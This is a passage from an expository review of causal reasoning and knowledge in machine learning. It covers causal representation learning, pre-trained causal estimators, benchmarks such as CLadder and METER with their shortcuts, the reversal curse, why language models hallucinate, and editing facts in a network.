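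Causal assumptions may also help a system adapt after a shift. *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models* (2023) considers places that record different variables. Suppose one clinic never records a gene that affects an illness. Under certain assumptions about the causal equations, the pattern of a network's prediction errors at that clinic contains information about the gene's effect. A second clinic that records the gene could use that information to predict the illness better than by ignoring the gene or filling in its average.

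### Finding the variables in pixels

Arjovsky and colleagues point out that causation happens between the things in front of the camera, not between pixels. In *Toward Causal Representation Learning* (2021), Bernhard Schölkopf, Bengio and others set out a programme for finding the hidden variables that describe those things. The goal is to turn raw data, such as images, into a small set of variables, such as an object's position and a lamp's brightness, together with the causal links between them. A robot with such a representation could work out what would happen if it changed only the lamp's brightness.

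Francesco Locatello and colleagues had already proved in 2019 that ordinary images alone are not enough to find these variables without further assumptions. Suppose each picture depends on a position z₁ and a brightness z₂, which vary independently and follow the same bell-shaped (normal) distribution around zero. Now define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The numbers u₁ and u₂ are also independent and follow the same distribution. A network that describes every picture by u₁ and u₂ can reproduce the pictures as well as one that uses position and brightness, so nobody could tell which description is right, even from unlimited pictures. But turning up the lamp changes both u₁ and u₂, whereas it changes only z₂ in the description that uses position and brightness.

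Training can use pairs of pictures that show the same scene before and after one thing has changed, and look for a description in which most pairs differ in only one number. Locatello and colleagues proved in 2020 that, under certain conditions, such pairs can be enough to identify the underlying factors, even if nobody says what changed. For hidden variables that influence one another, *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2023) proves that one intervention on each variable is enough to identify the causal model if all the relationships are linear. Without an intervention on every variable, different causal models can fit the data equally well.

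Even with the right variables, passive records may not reveal which ones cause which, as in the hospital example. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (Gendron, Witbrock and Dobbie, 2023) gives the example of smoking and cancer, which could be linked through tar in the lungs or by a gene that promotes both.

The proofs rest on assumptions that real data may not satisfy. Juan Gamella, Simon Bing and Jakob Runge (2025) built a simple optical experiment in which they controlled the lights and filters, so they knew the right variables. All the representative methods they tested failed to recover those variables, and most also failed on a simplified simulation. The theory is a good guide to what data to collect, but it has not yet led to methods that reliably find causes in camera images.

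### Learning from simulated causal models

Estimating effects from a table is easier in one respect, because somebody has already chosen the variables. Traditionally, an analyst picks assumptions and a statistical method for each new dataset, then fits the method to the data. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) describes networks that replace much of this work. Such a network takes the whole table as input, much as a chatbot takes a prompt, and estimates the effect of a treatment without further training.

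Its developers train it on simulated data:

1. A program draws a random structural causal model.
2. It uses the model to generate a table of passive records, each with a person's characteristics, treatment and outcome.
3. It replaces the equation for treatment, as do(T = t) requires, and computes the true result.
4. The network sees the table but not the model, and has to predict that result. Its error is −log q, where q is the probability (or probability density) that it gave to the right answer.

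Real records could not supply the right answers at this scale, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the treatment.

The first two such networks, Do-PFN and CausalPFN, appeared in 2025. They are small, with 7.3 million and 20 million weights, and differ mainly in what their simulators include. CausalPFN trains only on causal models in which the table records every common cause of treatment and outcome. Given enough records like the hospital's, it should estimate that treatment raises recovery by about ten points, as the adjustment formula does. It would give the same estimate if the other causal story that fits those records were true, even though treatment would then lower recovery by 14 points.

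Do-PFN's simulator also includes cases where observational data cannot determine the treatment's effect, such as those with hidden common causes. Its designers want the network to express more uncertainty in these cases. CausalFM, a successor from 2026, consists of separate networks for different assumptions. One handles instruments, which are variables that affect the outcome only through the treatment, such as a lottery for places on a training course. The user has to know which network suits the data.

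The causal hierarchy theorem still applies to these networks, because the simulator supplies the assumptions that an analyst would otherwise have to state. The CausalPFN paper proves that, as the table grows, the network's estimate approaches the true answer only if passive records determine that answer for the causal models in its simulator. The proof assumes that training has succeeded and that the real process resembles one the simulator can produce.

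Stith and colleagues report that the networks match or beat leading methods that analysts fit separately to each dataset, and work much faster. They compared the methods on two datasets based on a study of an American job-training programme, one with 16,177 people and the other with 2,675. The outcomes were simulated so that the researchers would know the true effects, and they depended only on recorded characteristics. This is a fair test of estimation when no common cause is missing, but it doesn't test how the networks perform when one is missing. Cresswell is also a co-author of CausalPFN.

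Stith and colleagues report that, as of September 2026, nobody had published a study of which simulators work best. *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) studies networks that only predict missing table entries, and finds that their performance on new tables depends mainly on how many different prediction tasks they trained on. A ten-column table can supply 5,120 tasks, since any column can be the target and any selection of the other nine can be the inputs. If causal networks behave similarly, a wider variety of simulated models may help more than longer tables, but it cannot answer a question when the records don't contain enough information to do so.

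### What developers use in practice

Economists, medical researchers and marketing departments routinely estimate causal effects, usually with randomised trials or methods fitted to one dataset at a time. Pre-trained estimators could speed up this work, but they analyse tabular data and do not make image classifiers or chatbots less brittle.

Neither invariance penalties nor causal representation learning has become a standard part of training large vision or language models. Developers more often change the data. Altering the training pictures, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe as a way of removing features, amounts to a crude intervention. If a developer pastes more than a third of the cows and camels onto randomly chosen backgrounds, the background predicts the animal less accurately than shape does, and a network trained in the ordinary way relies on shape. The randomised scenes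 that almost closed the gap for the robot system CSWAM worked similarly.

This approach relies on causal knowledge from the developer, who has to realise that backgrounds do not matter and be able to change them easily. That is easy in a robot simulator but much harder with medical records, because changing a patient's age on paper does not show how an older patient would have responded. For language models, some researchers have instead used reinforcement learning on causal questions, which rewards right answers without prescribing a causal model inside the network.

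## Whether language models reason about causes

Judging whether training on causal questions helps a language model requires knowing how well models answer such questions without that training. A model can answer that smoking causes cancer because the claim appears thousands of times in its training text. But suppose somebody describes a new machine in which opening valve A closes valve B, and a tank fills only while B is open. The model has to work out from the description what opening A does to the tank, because no web page contains the answer.

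Results also depend on how researchers ask the question. Some make the model answer at once with a single word, others let it write out intermediate steps, and a few let it run programs or experiments. A model that fails when it has to answer at once may succeed when it can work through the problem first.

### Recalling causes

In a 2023 study, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave language models the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which one causes the other. Earlier algorithms worked from tables of measurements. The language models had only the names, but they were right up to 97% of the time, 13 percentage points better than the best earlier method. They also scored 92% on a set of everyday "what if" questions. However, the researchers found signs that the models had memorised parts of the dataset of variable pairs, and warned that the models failed unpredictably.

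Matej Zečević and colleagues gave a sceptical explanation the same year, calling language models "causal parrots". Text contains many statements of causal fact, so a model can learn to associate "causes" with "altitude" and "temperature", in that order. It then answers a causal question from a correlation between words.

Such recall is still useful. An analyst with the hospital's records needs to know whether severity came before treatment, and a model trained on medical textbooks can often supply that information. But recall does not help with unfamiliar cases like the valves, which are the subject of the critics' claim.

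### CLadder and its shortcuts

CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, was the best-known attempt to test reasoning separately from recall. It is a program that draws a small causal model, turns it into a story with percentages, and computes the right answer to a yes-or-no question. The questions cover seeing, doing and imagining, the three levels of Pearl's hierarchy. Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, reprint an example about doing:

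- Among patients not assigned a drug, 30% have freckles and 18% take all their assigned drugs.
- Among patients assigned the drug, 29% have freckles and 59% take all their assigned drugs.
- Will taking all assigned drugs increase the chance of freckles?

An unobserved factor may influence both who takes the drugs and who has freckles, so comparing takers with non-takers would be misleading. But if assignment affects freckles only through taking the drugs, it can serve as an instrument. Assignment raises drug-taking by 41 points and changes freckles by −1 point. The estimated effect of taking the drugs is therefore −1/41, or about −2.4 percentage points, so the answer is no.

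GPT-4 scored 62% in the original study, where guessing would give 50%. Recent reasoning models score above 90%. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (October 2026), Clarke, Karn and colleagues argued that these scores probably come from shortcuts. They generated 9,866 new questions with the CLadder program and found that simple features of the wording often revealed the answer. A model can answer most questions about the effect of an action just by comparing the first two percentages and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". In the freckles question, 29 is less than 30, so the answer is no.

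The rule fails on another question that Yu and Zhou reprint. In it, assignment to a drug raises the share of patients with low cholesterol from 71% to 76% and lowers the share who have a sister from 48% to 8%. CLadder's stories need not be realistic. Comparing the first two percentages suggests that having a sister makes low cholesterol more likely. The correct calculation divides the 5-point rise by the 40-point fall, which gives an effect of −12.5 percentage points, so the answer is again no.

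To measure how well such rules work, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a program that takes a vote among many simple decision trees. Its inputs were only surface features, such as the length of the question, the first two percentages, and whether words like "not" appeared. It got 87% of the questions right.

They then removed information that a causal reasoner should need. Deleting the background conditions, the description of what affects what, or both lowered the accuracy of five frontier models by 0.6 to 4.2 points. Even when they deleted percentages, which made the answer impossible to calculate, the models scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

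GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 runs, but when "hard" was removed from "hard-working", it answered incorrectly nearly every time. On an almost identical question with different variable names, it was right only 8% of the time. These runs appear to have used GPT-5.2 without its reasoning mode, which Clarke and colleagues list separately.

CLadder questions have been public since 2023, so recent models may have trained on them. Clarke and colleagues showed how much this could help by training four small open models on CLadder examples. All four scored between 52% and 64% before training, above 80% after 2,000 examples, and above 94% after 16,000. The researchers cannot confirm that commercial models had such training, because the developers do not publish their data.

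### What the shortcuts leave unexplained

The scores on particular types of question are harder to explain by shortcuts alone.

| | All questions | Effect of an action | Counterfactuals with fixed rules | Collider bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 86.8% | 96.8% | 48.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 without reasoning | 81.4% | 96.2% | 70.1% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 94.7% | 99.6% | 94.0% | 94.5% |
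| GPT-5.6 Sol without reasoning | 84.4% | 97.4% | 72.2% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning | 93.5% | 99.1% | 93.4% | 69.7% |

On questions about the effect of an action, the forest does almost as well as the reasoning models, so a high score there isn't evidence of causal reasoning. But on counterfactuals with fixed rules, the forest does no better than a coin toss, while both reasoning models are right more than 90% of the time. A language model could have learned subtler patterns than a forest can use, but letting GPT-5.5 reason raised its score on these questions by 24 points, and a memorised pattern should help about as much when the model answers instantly.

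Collider bias arises when two things influence a third. If a school admits pupils who are good at music or at sport, its pupils who are good at one will usually be less likely to be good at the other, although neither talent affects the other. CLadder's questions on this ask whether one such thing affects the other, and the answer is always no, or yes if the question asks whether it does *not*. This is the easiest shortcut in the set, yet GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning gets 30% of these questions wrong. If it had learned the program's patterns, it would probably have learned this one.

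The deletion tests are also less damaging than they look. In the freckles question, the four percentages make it almost obvious that assignment is an instrument, so a good reasoner could guess the missing causal structure. When the percentages are missing too, a model forced to answer yes or no may reasonably use common sense, and CLadder's easier stories mostly follow one pattern. The tests show that the stories contain hints, but a model need not rely on them when it has the numbers.

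Clarke and colleagues are right that a high CLadder score is not enough to show that a model can reason about causes. They recommend comparing language models with a simple model trained on the same public data, or keeping the question generator secret. But their results do not show that reasoning models lack this ability, and the gains from writing out steps suggest that they have some of it.

### The CounterBench puzzle

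Their remaining argument is that the scores do not carry over to CounterBench, another set of yes-or-no questions about formal counterfactuals, which uses abstract names. A question in this style might say that Blim causes Dax, that Dax or Fep causes Wug, and that Blim occurred and Fep did not, then ask whether Wug would have occurred without Blim. (This example is invented, and the answer is no.) Clarke and colleagues found that every commercial model they tested performed at chance on 1,200 questions. GPT-3.5 scored 48.6%, GPT-5.5 with reasoning 50.3%, and GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning 52.1%.

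Language models have probably improved on such questions over three years. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) got very different results in *The Illusion of What If*. They ran six frontier models on CounterBench, and all of them scored between 77% and 86%. GPT-5.5 scored 83.6%.

Clarke and colleagues asked for one-word answers, which could explain low scores for models that had no chance to work through the chain. It doesn't explain the reasoning models' scores well, because those models normally write out their steps before answering. The researchers may also have made a mistake in posing the questions or reading the answers. For example, a model that gave the same answer every time would score 50% if half of the right answers were yes.

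Mistakes in the answer key could also lower scores, but probably not to near 50%. The best model in the tests by Wang and colleagues scored 86%, so if the key's errors are random, no more than about 14% of its answers should be wrong, and a perfect reasoner should score at least 86%. In the tests by Clarke and colleagues, a random forest trained only on CLadder scored 79% on CounterBench, so their answer key was not random either. The two teams may have used different prompts or versions of the test. Until somebody reruns both procedures on the same questions, the scores near 50% are weak evidence that the models cannot reason about counterfactuals.

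### Taking away the names

A model that relies on remembered facts should do worse when a question hides what the variables are. Yu and Zhou tested this in June 2026 by replacing the variable names in CLadder questions with placeholders, so that "smoking" became X₁ and "cancer" became X₂. The percentages and the causal structure were meant to stay the same.

| Accuracy on questions about doing | Original names | Placeholders |
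|---|---|---|
| Five models with 3.8 to 14 billion weights | 61.8% | 54.2% |
| Nine models with 70 billion weights or more | 64.2% | 57.5% |

The loss was greatest on topics where people have strong expectations. With placeholders, the five smaller models lost 21 points on stories about vaccines and 12 on stories about smoking, but did better on stories about water. When the original story already used made-up words, replacing them made no difference on average. This is good evidence that the models were using what they knew about the real things, as the parrot explanation predicts.

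However, Yu and Zhou compared the probabilities that each model gave to "yes" and "no" as its first word, so the models had to answer without writing out any arithmetic. Few people could solve the freckles question that way. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, lost only 3.2 points, although about 20% of its outputs contained no usable answer. Clarke and colleagues have better evidence on newer models. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.2% on CLadder's easier questions, 94.1% on stories with nonsense words and 95.2% on stories that contradict common sense. Familiar names therefore made no visible difference to its accuracy, though some of its success may have come from other shortcuts.

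The replacement also damaged some questions. For example, "Will drinking coffee increase the chance of ringing alarm?" became a question about whether "X₂ coffee" would do so. In the printed version of the freckles question, the last placeholder stands for the treatment instead of the freckles, which changes what the question asks. Yu and Zhou acknowledge some awkward grammar but point out that the loss was concentrated in particular subjects and types of question, which clumsy wording alone would not explain.

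They found larger losses on two tests of everyday causal knowledge, and on one of them the large models lost almost 30 points. But they replaced every noun in those tests. If a question says that an X₁ fell on an X₂, even a person cannot tell whether the X₂ broke, because the answer depends on whether the X₁ is a hammer or a feather. The losses show that the original questions require knowledge, as their designers intended.

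One result suggests that a model can have an ability that its immediate answers don't show. With five worked examples in the prompt, the 14-billion-weight model, Qwen2.5-14B, got 72.2% of the placeholder questions right, compared with 64.0% of the original questions without examples. The smaller models did not benefit in this way. By the test used for other failures of reasoning, Qwen2.5-14B had some of the ability but did not use it reliably.

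### Reasoning from a passage

Most people meet causal questions in reports and conversations, without a list of probabilities. *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,145 passages, each with three multiple-choice questions. One is about a cause or effect that the passage gives, one about what a new action would do, and one about what would have happened if something had been different. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote most of the questions, and people then edited and filtered them. To prevent models from relying on recall, Li and colleagues kept only pairs of events that three leading models could not link without the passage.

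| | Finding the cause or effect | New action | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, with examples | 93.3% | 84.7% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5, with examples | 92.9% | 83.8% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning version, with examples | 90.5% | 82.5% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-Next, ordinary version, with examples | 86.0% | 74.2% | 66.3% |
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

The human scores are averages for five students with a background in language technology, who answered 100 of the items. People found the counterfactuals only slightly harder than the other questions, while the best model's accuracy fell by 16 points. The results for the two versions of Qwen3-Next also suggest that training a model to reason helps more as the questions move further from the content of the passage.

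Gemini 3 Flash also made different kinds of mistakes. When it failed to find a cause, it most often picked a true but irrelevant detail. About half of its wrong answers to counterfactual questions included a claim the passage did not support. In one of the paper's examples, the passage says that a heart procedure restores blood flow, and the wrong answer adds that the procedure halves mortality.

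METER is a good test of whether models stick to what they have read, but a less direct test of causal reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the answers to its counterfactual questions, and people checked them, but no formula determines which answers are right. A model may also lose points for using correct medical knowledge from outside the text. In one experiment, highlighting the relevant sentences raised accuracy on counterfactuals by 4.6 points, which suggests that some models had trouble picking out the evidence.

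Wang and colleagues moved further from formal problems with WhatIfBench, a set of 220 open questions such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. Many have no single right answer, so GPT-5.4 checked whether each response supported the causal links it asserted and scored the whole response against a list of requirements written for that question. GPT-5.5 did best with an average of 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. The most common fault in weak responses was linking one event to another without explaining the mechanism.

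It is hard to tell whether 64.6 is a poor score, because Wang and colleagues do not report how people would score on the same questions. A historian might also lose points for leaving out a mechanism on the list. The grading does seem to measure something, since its scores agreed well with human graders' scores and responses that only restated the question got 6 points. Claude Sonnet 5 ranked the six models in the same order as GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 did not simply favour a model from the same company. But the check on causal links tests only whether the response itself supports them, so a coherent but false story can do well on that half of the score.

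### Training on causal questions

If language models can reason about causes but do so unreliably, training might make them reliable. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion weights. Each question gave the complete causal model for ten yes-or-no variables, including all the probabilities, and asked for the probability of one of them. The language models therefore only had to calculate the consequences of given causes, not discover causes from data.

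The length of that calculation depends on how one does it. Suppose the ten variables form a chain in which each affects only the next, and the question asks how likely the last is if somebody sets the first. One method adds up every combination of the eight variables in between, which takes 2⁸ = 256 products of nine numbers each. A better one moves along the chain, using

P(Vₖ₊₁ = 1) = P(Vₖ₊₁ = 1 | Vₖ = 1) · P(Vₖ = 1) + P(Vₖ₊₁ = 1 | Vₖ = 0) · P(Vₖ = 0)

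This takes eight steps with two products each, so there are far fewer places to make a slip.

Lu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised training. In reinforcement learning, the language model wrote out its reasoning and earned most of its reward only if the final probability was correct to within 0.01. In the main supervised version, the model learned to give the correct probability without writing out any steps. They trained on one level of question at a time and tested on all three, always with new causal models.

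The results depended on size:

- At 7 and 32 billion weights, reinforcement learning beat supervised training on questions about seeing and doing. It also did better on levels that the model had not trained on.
- At 3 billion weights, supervised training won on all three levels when the model trained and tested on the same one. The small model rarely got a calculation right at the start, so it had few successes to learn from. In the end it stopped calculating and simply guessed.
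- On counterfactuals, supervised training won at every size if the model had also trained on counterfactuals.

The larger models learned to work through the variables a few at a time, and they made fewer mistakes such as treating an intervention as an observation. Another language model, o4-mini, judged most of these mistakes. Its judgments matched one researcher's in 25 of 30 sampled cases when identifying reasoning errors and in 37 of 40 when identifying the method used.

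Part of the advantage came from writing out reasoning before answering, not from the training. On questions about seeing and doing, the 32-billion-weight model did better with written steps and no fine-tuning than it did after supervised fine-tuning to answer at once. This is another reason not to generalise from instant answers.

None of the models learned the right method for counterfactuals, which is to infer the background factors from what did happen and carry them into an imagined copy of the system to work out what would have happened. In the reasoning that Lu and colleagues read, no model attempted this before or after training, and a hint describing the method hardly helped. Rewarding right answers can strengthen steps that a model already takes sometimes, but it gives little guidance on a method that the model never tries.

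The gains also appeared only on exercises similar to the training questions. Moving from one level to another is real transfer, since the questions require different calculations, but the same program generated all the questions in the same format. Clarke and colleagues tested transfer to a different benchmark, CounterBench, with their four small open models. After training on 4,000 CLadder examples, the models scored between 59% and 72%, up from about 50%. The random forest scored 79%, so the improvement may have come from similarities in wording between the benchmarks. Neither study shows that a model trained on causal exercises gives better advice about a drug or a policy.

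### Agents that run experiments

The causal hierarchy theorem limits what passive records can establish, but a model that can act can also run trials of its own.

Andrew Lampinen and colleagues showed in 2023 that an agent can learn to discover causes by experiment without running experiments during training. They trained agents to imitate records of an expert who changed variables one at a time, saw which ones affected a goal, and then used the best one. When they put the agents into new systems with causal links that had never appeared in the records, the agents ran their own experiments and used the results to reach the goal. A language model could do something similar after seeing a few examples with explanations.

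These agents passively learned a procedure for finding causes, then used it after training to find the causes themselves. This answers the argument that a system trained only on text can never get beyond correlation, provided that the system can act when somebody uses it. But the agents were small, and their experiments were much easier to repeat than a medical trial. Suppose a treatment raises recovery from 60% to 70%. In a randomized trial with ten patients in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 21 percentage points, so an agent would learn almost nothing. With 400 in each group, the standard error is about 3.4 points and the effect becomes clear, but the agent has to treat 800 patients.

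Recent agents have become much better at learning by trial and error in games, as the steep rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 showed. This is strong evidence that language models can discover how an unfamiliar system works. Such discovery is easier in games, however, because the agent can usually see what each action changes and nothing outside the game interferes.

NewtonBench, which Tianshi Zheng and colleagues released in 2025, comes closer to scientific work. Agents experiment on simulated physical systems whose laws differ from the real ones, so a remembered formula gives the wrong answer. The leading models of the time could find some of these laws, but they did much worse when the systems were more complicated or the measurements contained even a little noise. Running code helped weaker models with the arithmetic, but some stronger models did worse with it because they started fitting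 formulas too early and settled for a roughly correct one instead of experimenting further.

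## Storing, retrieving and revising knowledge

An agent that discovers a law by experiment must store it to use it again. A person can write it into a knowledge base as an explicit rule, training can encode it in the network's weights, or the system can save it as text and look it up when a question requires it. These options differ in how much work it takes to add a fact, whether people can inspect and correct it, and how easily the system can combine it with other facts.

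### Writing common sense by hand

Cyc, which Lenat started in 1984, is the largest attempt to write everyday knowledge down by hand. Lenat explained in 1995 that a program needs common sense before it can read, yet reading is the obvious way to acquire common sense. For example, in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police. If the word were "advocated" instead of "feared", "they" would mean the demonstrators. The grammar is the same, so a program can only tell which is meant if it knows about police and demonstrators. To get around this, the team planned to enter about a million rules by hand, after which Cyc would gather more knowledge by reading and learning, starting in the mid-1990s.

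Textbooks rarely state such rules because everybody knows them. For example, half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. To find these rules, Cyc's staff read ordinary text and asked what the writer had taken for granted. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example of a horse led into a barn "while its head was still wet". The writer assumes that horses have heads and barns do not. Staff then made each rule as general as they could while keeping it usually true, so "horses have heads" became "animals have heads".

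A general rule can save people from entering millions of specific ones by hand. The 10,000 most common kinds of living thing form about 50 million pairs, and Cyc would need a separate rule for each pair, such as one stating that no moose is a mouse. Cyc's staff instead connected it to the standard biological classification and added one rule: two groups have no members in common unless one is a subgroup of the other.

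Lenat and Marcus show how Cyc combines rules to infer that a parent who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. A daughter is a child, and people love their children. A first step is a significant accomplishment, and the parent saw it happen. People are happy when someone they love accomplishes something significant, and happy people smile. Cyc assumes that the parent is not smiling and derives a contradiction from these rules. Each rule is only usually true, so the argument supports the conclusion but doesn't prove it. If six rules each held 95% of the time, independently, all six would hold about 74% of the time.

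Cyc therefore collects arguments for and against an answer and usually gives more weight to the more specific ones. In Lenat and Marcus's example, most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most residents of Vitoria speak Basque, so Cyc concludes that Fred from Vitoria probably speaks Basque. Cyc also files every rule under one or more contexts. The rule "You can see other people's noses" belongs to a context that assumes daylight and working eyes, so it doesn't conflict with "you cannot see anything" in the context of total darkness.

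Cyc's logical language can express beliefs about other people's beliefs, which most knowledge graphs cannot, but general-purpose reasoning in it is extremely slow. To get around this, the team wrote more than 1,100 specialised reasoning programs. Lenat admits in a footnote that the general-purpose program timed out on over a million queries in a row, and that the team quietly switched it off.

### What became of Cyc

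By 2023, Cyc contained tens of millions of rules and assertions and had taken 2,000 person-years of work. Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) estimates that its 30 million or so assertions cost about $200 million, or roughly $7 each.

Cyc did find uses in medical research. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic that used Cyc to find patients for clinical studies based on requests doctors typed in English. In another project, Cyc started from correlations between genetic mutations and diseases and searched for a causal chain to explain each one. A chain from a mutation to early osteoporosis, for instance, also implied slightly raised vitamin D levels, a prediction that the correlation alone could not provide and that researchers could check in the patients' records.

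Liu nevertheless calls the project a failure, because the independent learning that Lenat repeatedly predicted never happened. Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, published little about what the system could do and did not enter it in public benchmarks, so there is hardly any public evidence on whether Cyc's common sense made a program less brittle. The proper test would have compared the same program with and without it. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), which is sympathetic to the project's goal, describes a lukewarm reception outside Cycorp and suggests that the system being closed may be one reason.

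Language models provide better evidence against Lenat's reason for starting by hand. By 2020, they had scored above 90% on a standard collection of sentences like the one about the police. They had learned from text, without a hand-written store of common sense, so the circularity was less of an obstacle than Lenat thought.

In a 2023 paper, Lenat and Marcus still saw a role for Cyc. They proposed that it could check a language model's claims, supply true statements for training, draw further conclusions from a conversation, and explain answers with a full record of the rules behind them. In return, language models could translate English into Cyc's logical language, so that adding new rules would take much less work. Cyc can only check a claim that has been translated correctly, however, and the paper reports no test of a combined system. It does include one translation by GPT-3, of a question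 about whether "you" had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. GPT-3 mistakenly made the date, rather than "you", the subject of "touched". The Cyc team thought this might be close enough for Cyc to repair, and models have improved greatly since GPT-3.

### Facts that work in one direction

A language model learns facts from its training text without anyone entering them, but it doesn't store them as a knowledge base would. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne, each worded in 30 different ways. Given the description, the model could supply the name 96.7% of the time if the training sentences had put the description first, but almost never if they had put the name first. In the second case, it gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one.

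The way training works helps to explain this. A sentence that starts with "Uriah Hawthorne" trains the network to predict the composition from the name, but not the name from the composition. In a knowledge graph, a single record supports lookups in both directions.

Berglund and colleagues found signs of the same problem with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. GPT-4 could easily reverse a fact that was in the prompt, so it was able to make the inference but had not made it during training.

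Several remedies change how models are trained. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved their answers to reverse questions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined related remedies that hide words and train the network to fill them in. These worked only if training also made the network predict the entity that the reverse question asks for. Inside the networks, each fact looked more like two separate entries, one for each direction, than a single shared one.

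Current models do much better on reverse questions. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the passage that led up to it. Without intermediate steps, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse questions about facts it had stored. Letting it write out intermediate steps raised these scores by 12 and 19 points respectively, narrowing the gap to about two points.

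In a multiple-choice test, all the models could also recognise the answer to a reverse question about as well as the answer to a direct one. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that the models associate the two entities in both directions. But a model could pass such a test with only the forward association. Asked which band first played at the Boardwalk club, it could recall where each band on the list first played and choose the one that matches.

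Writing out steps may help in the same way. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) trained models to propose candidates and check each against what they remembered. This helped, but strict reversals remained hard, and putting the facts in the prompt worked better. A model can propose famous bands more easily than an invented composer when nothing in the question hints at the composer. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) similarly argues that reasoning helps a model use evidence it has, but does not guarantee that the model can retrieve that evidence from its weights.

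Reversal is one case of a wider problem with recall. By Calderon and colleagues' measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. But without intermediate steps they could not reliably recall about a quarter to a third of them, and even with steps they failed on 11–12%. Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages but could directly recall only 63.3% of those, compared with 84.6% for the most-visited pages.

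The definitions account for some of this gap. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as known only if the model answered all four questions about it. The passage may also have helped the model guess. But the difference between rare and popular facts is hard to explain this way, because the same definitions applied to both.

### Why models guess

A model that lacks a fact may invent one, an error known as hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open model three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

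They trace part of the problem to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate text. Their proof links writing true statements to the easier task of recognising them:

e ≥ 2c − V/W − δ

Here e is the share of the model's statements that are false, V and W are the numbers of plausible true and false statements, and δ is a calibration error that is usually small after this stage. The term c is the error rate when the model's probabilities are used to sort an even mixture of true and random false statements. Birthdays that never appeared in training follow no pattern, so c is close to one half. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so V/W is 1/364, and almost all of the model's statements about these birthdays will be false.

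A related result uses the share of facts that the training text mentions exactly once to estimate how many facts are missing from it. If 20% of birthdays appear once, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Hallucination is still avoidable, because a model that always said "I don't know" would make no such errors, although it would imitate the text poorly.

Later training could teach models to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Suppose a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. A model with a 10% chance of being right would average 0.1 points by guessing, so it should always guess. If the test instead deducted t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above t. A penalty of three points, for example,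 sets the threshold at 75%.

When OpenAI announced the paper, it compared two of its own models on a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini was right 24% of the time and wrong 75% of the time. GPT-5-thinking-mini was right 22% of the time and wrong 26% of the time, and it declined to answer the other 52%. o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, but if each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, it would score −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

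### Changing one fact

Suppose the prime minister of an invented country, Norland, changes from Ann Berg to Carl Holm. A model trained before the change needs an update, and the update should affect some answers and leave others alone:

| Question | Should the answer change? | What the answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| Who is Norland's prime minister? | Yes | The new fact |
| What office does Carl Holm hold? | Yes | The new fact in reverse |
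| Who is married to Norland's prime minister? | Yes | The new fact and Holm's marriage |
| Is Ann Berg still in office? | Yes | The rule that there is one prime minister at a time |
| Who was prime minister five years ago? | No | The date of the change |
| Where was Ann Berg born? | No | An unrelated fact |

A well-known editing method from 2022, ROME, treats a layer of the network as a lookup table. The layer's weights W turn a list of numbers k, which stands for "Norland" in the question, into a list that leads to the answer. To make it produce a new list v instead, ROME changes the weights to

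W' = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ

where u is a list of numbers chosen so that uᵀk = 1 and uᵀ has little effect on other inputs. Multiplying W' by k then gives exactly v. But a question that mentions only Carl Holm produces a different input, so the edit barely affects it. The answer about the prime minister's spouse may also come from weights that the edit never touched.

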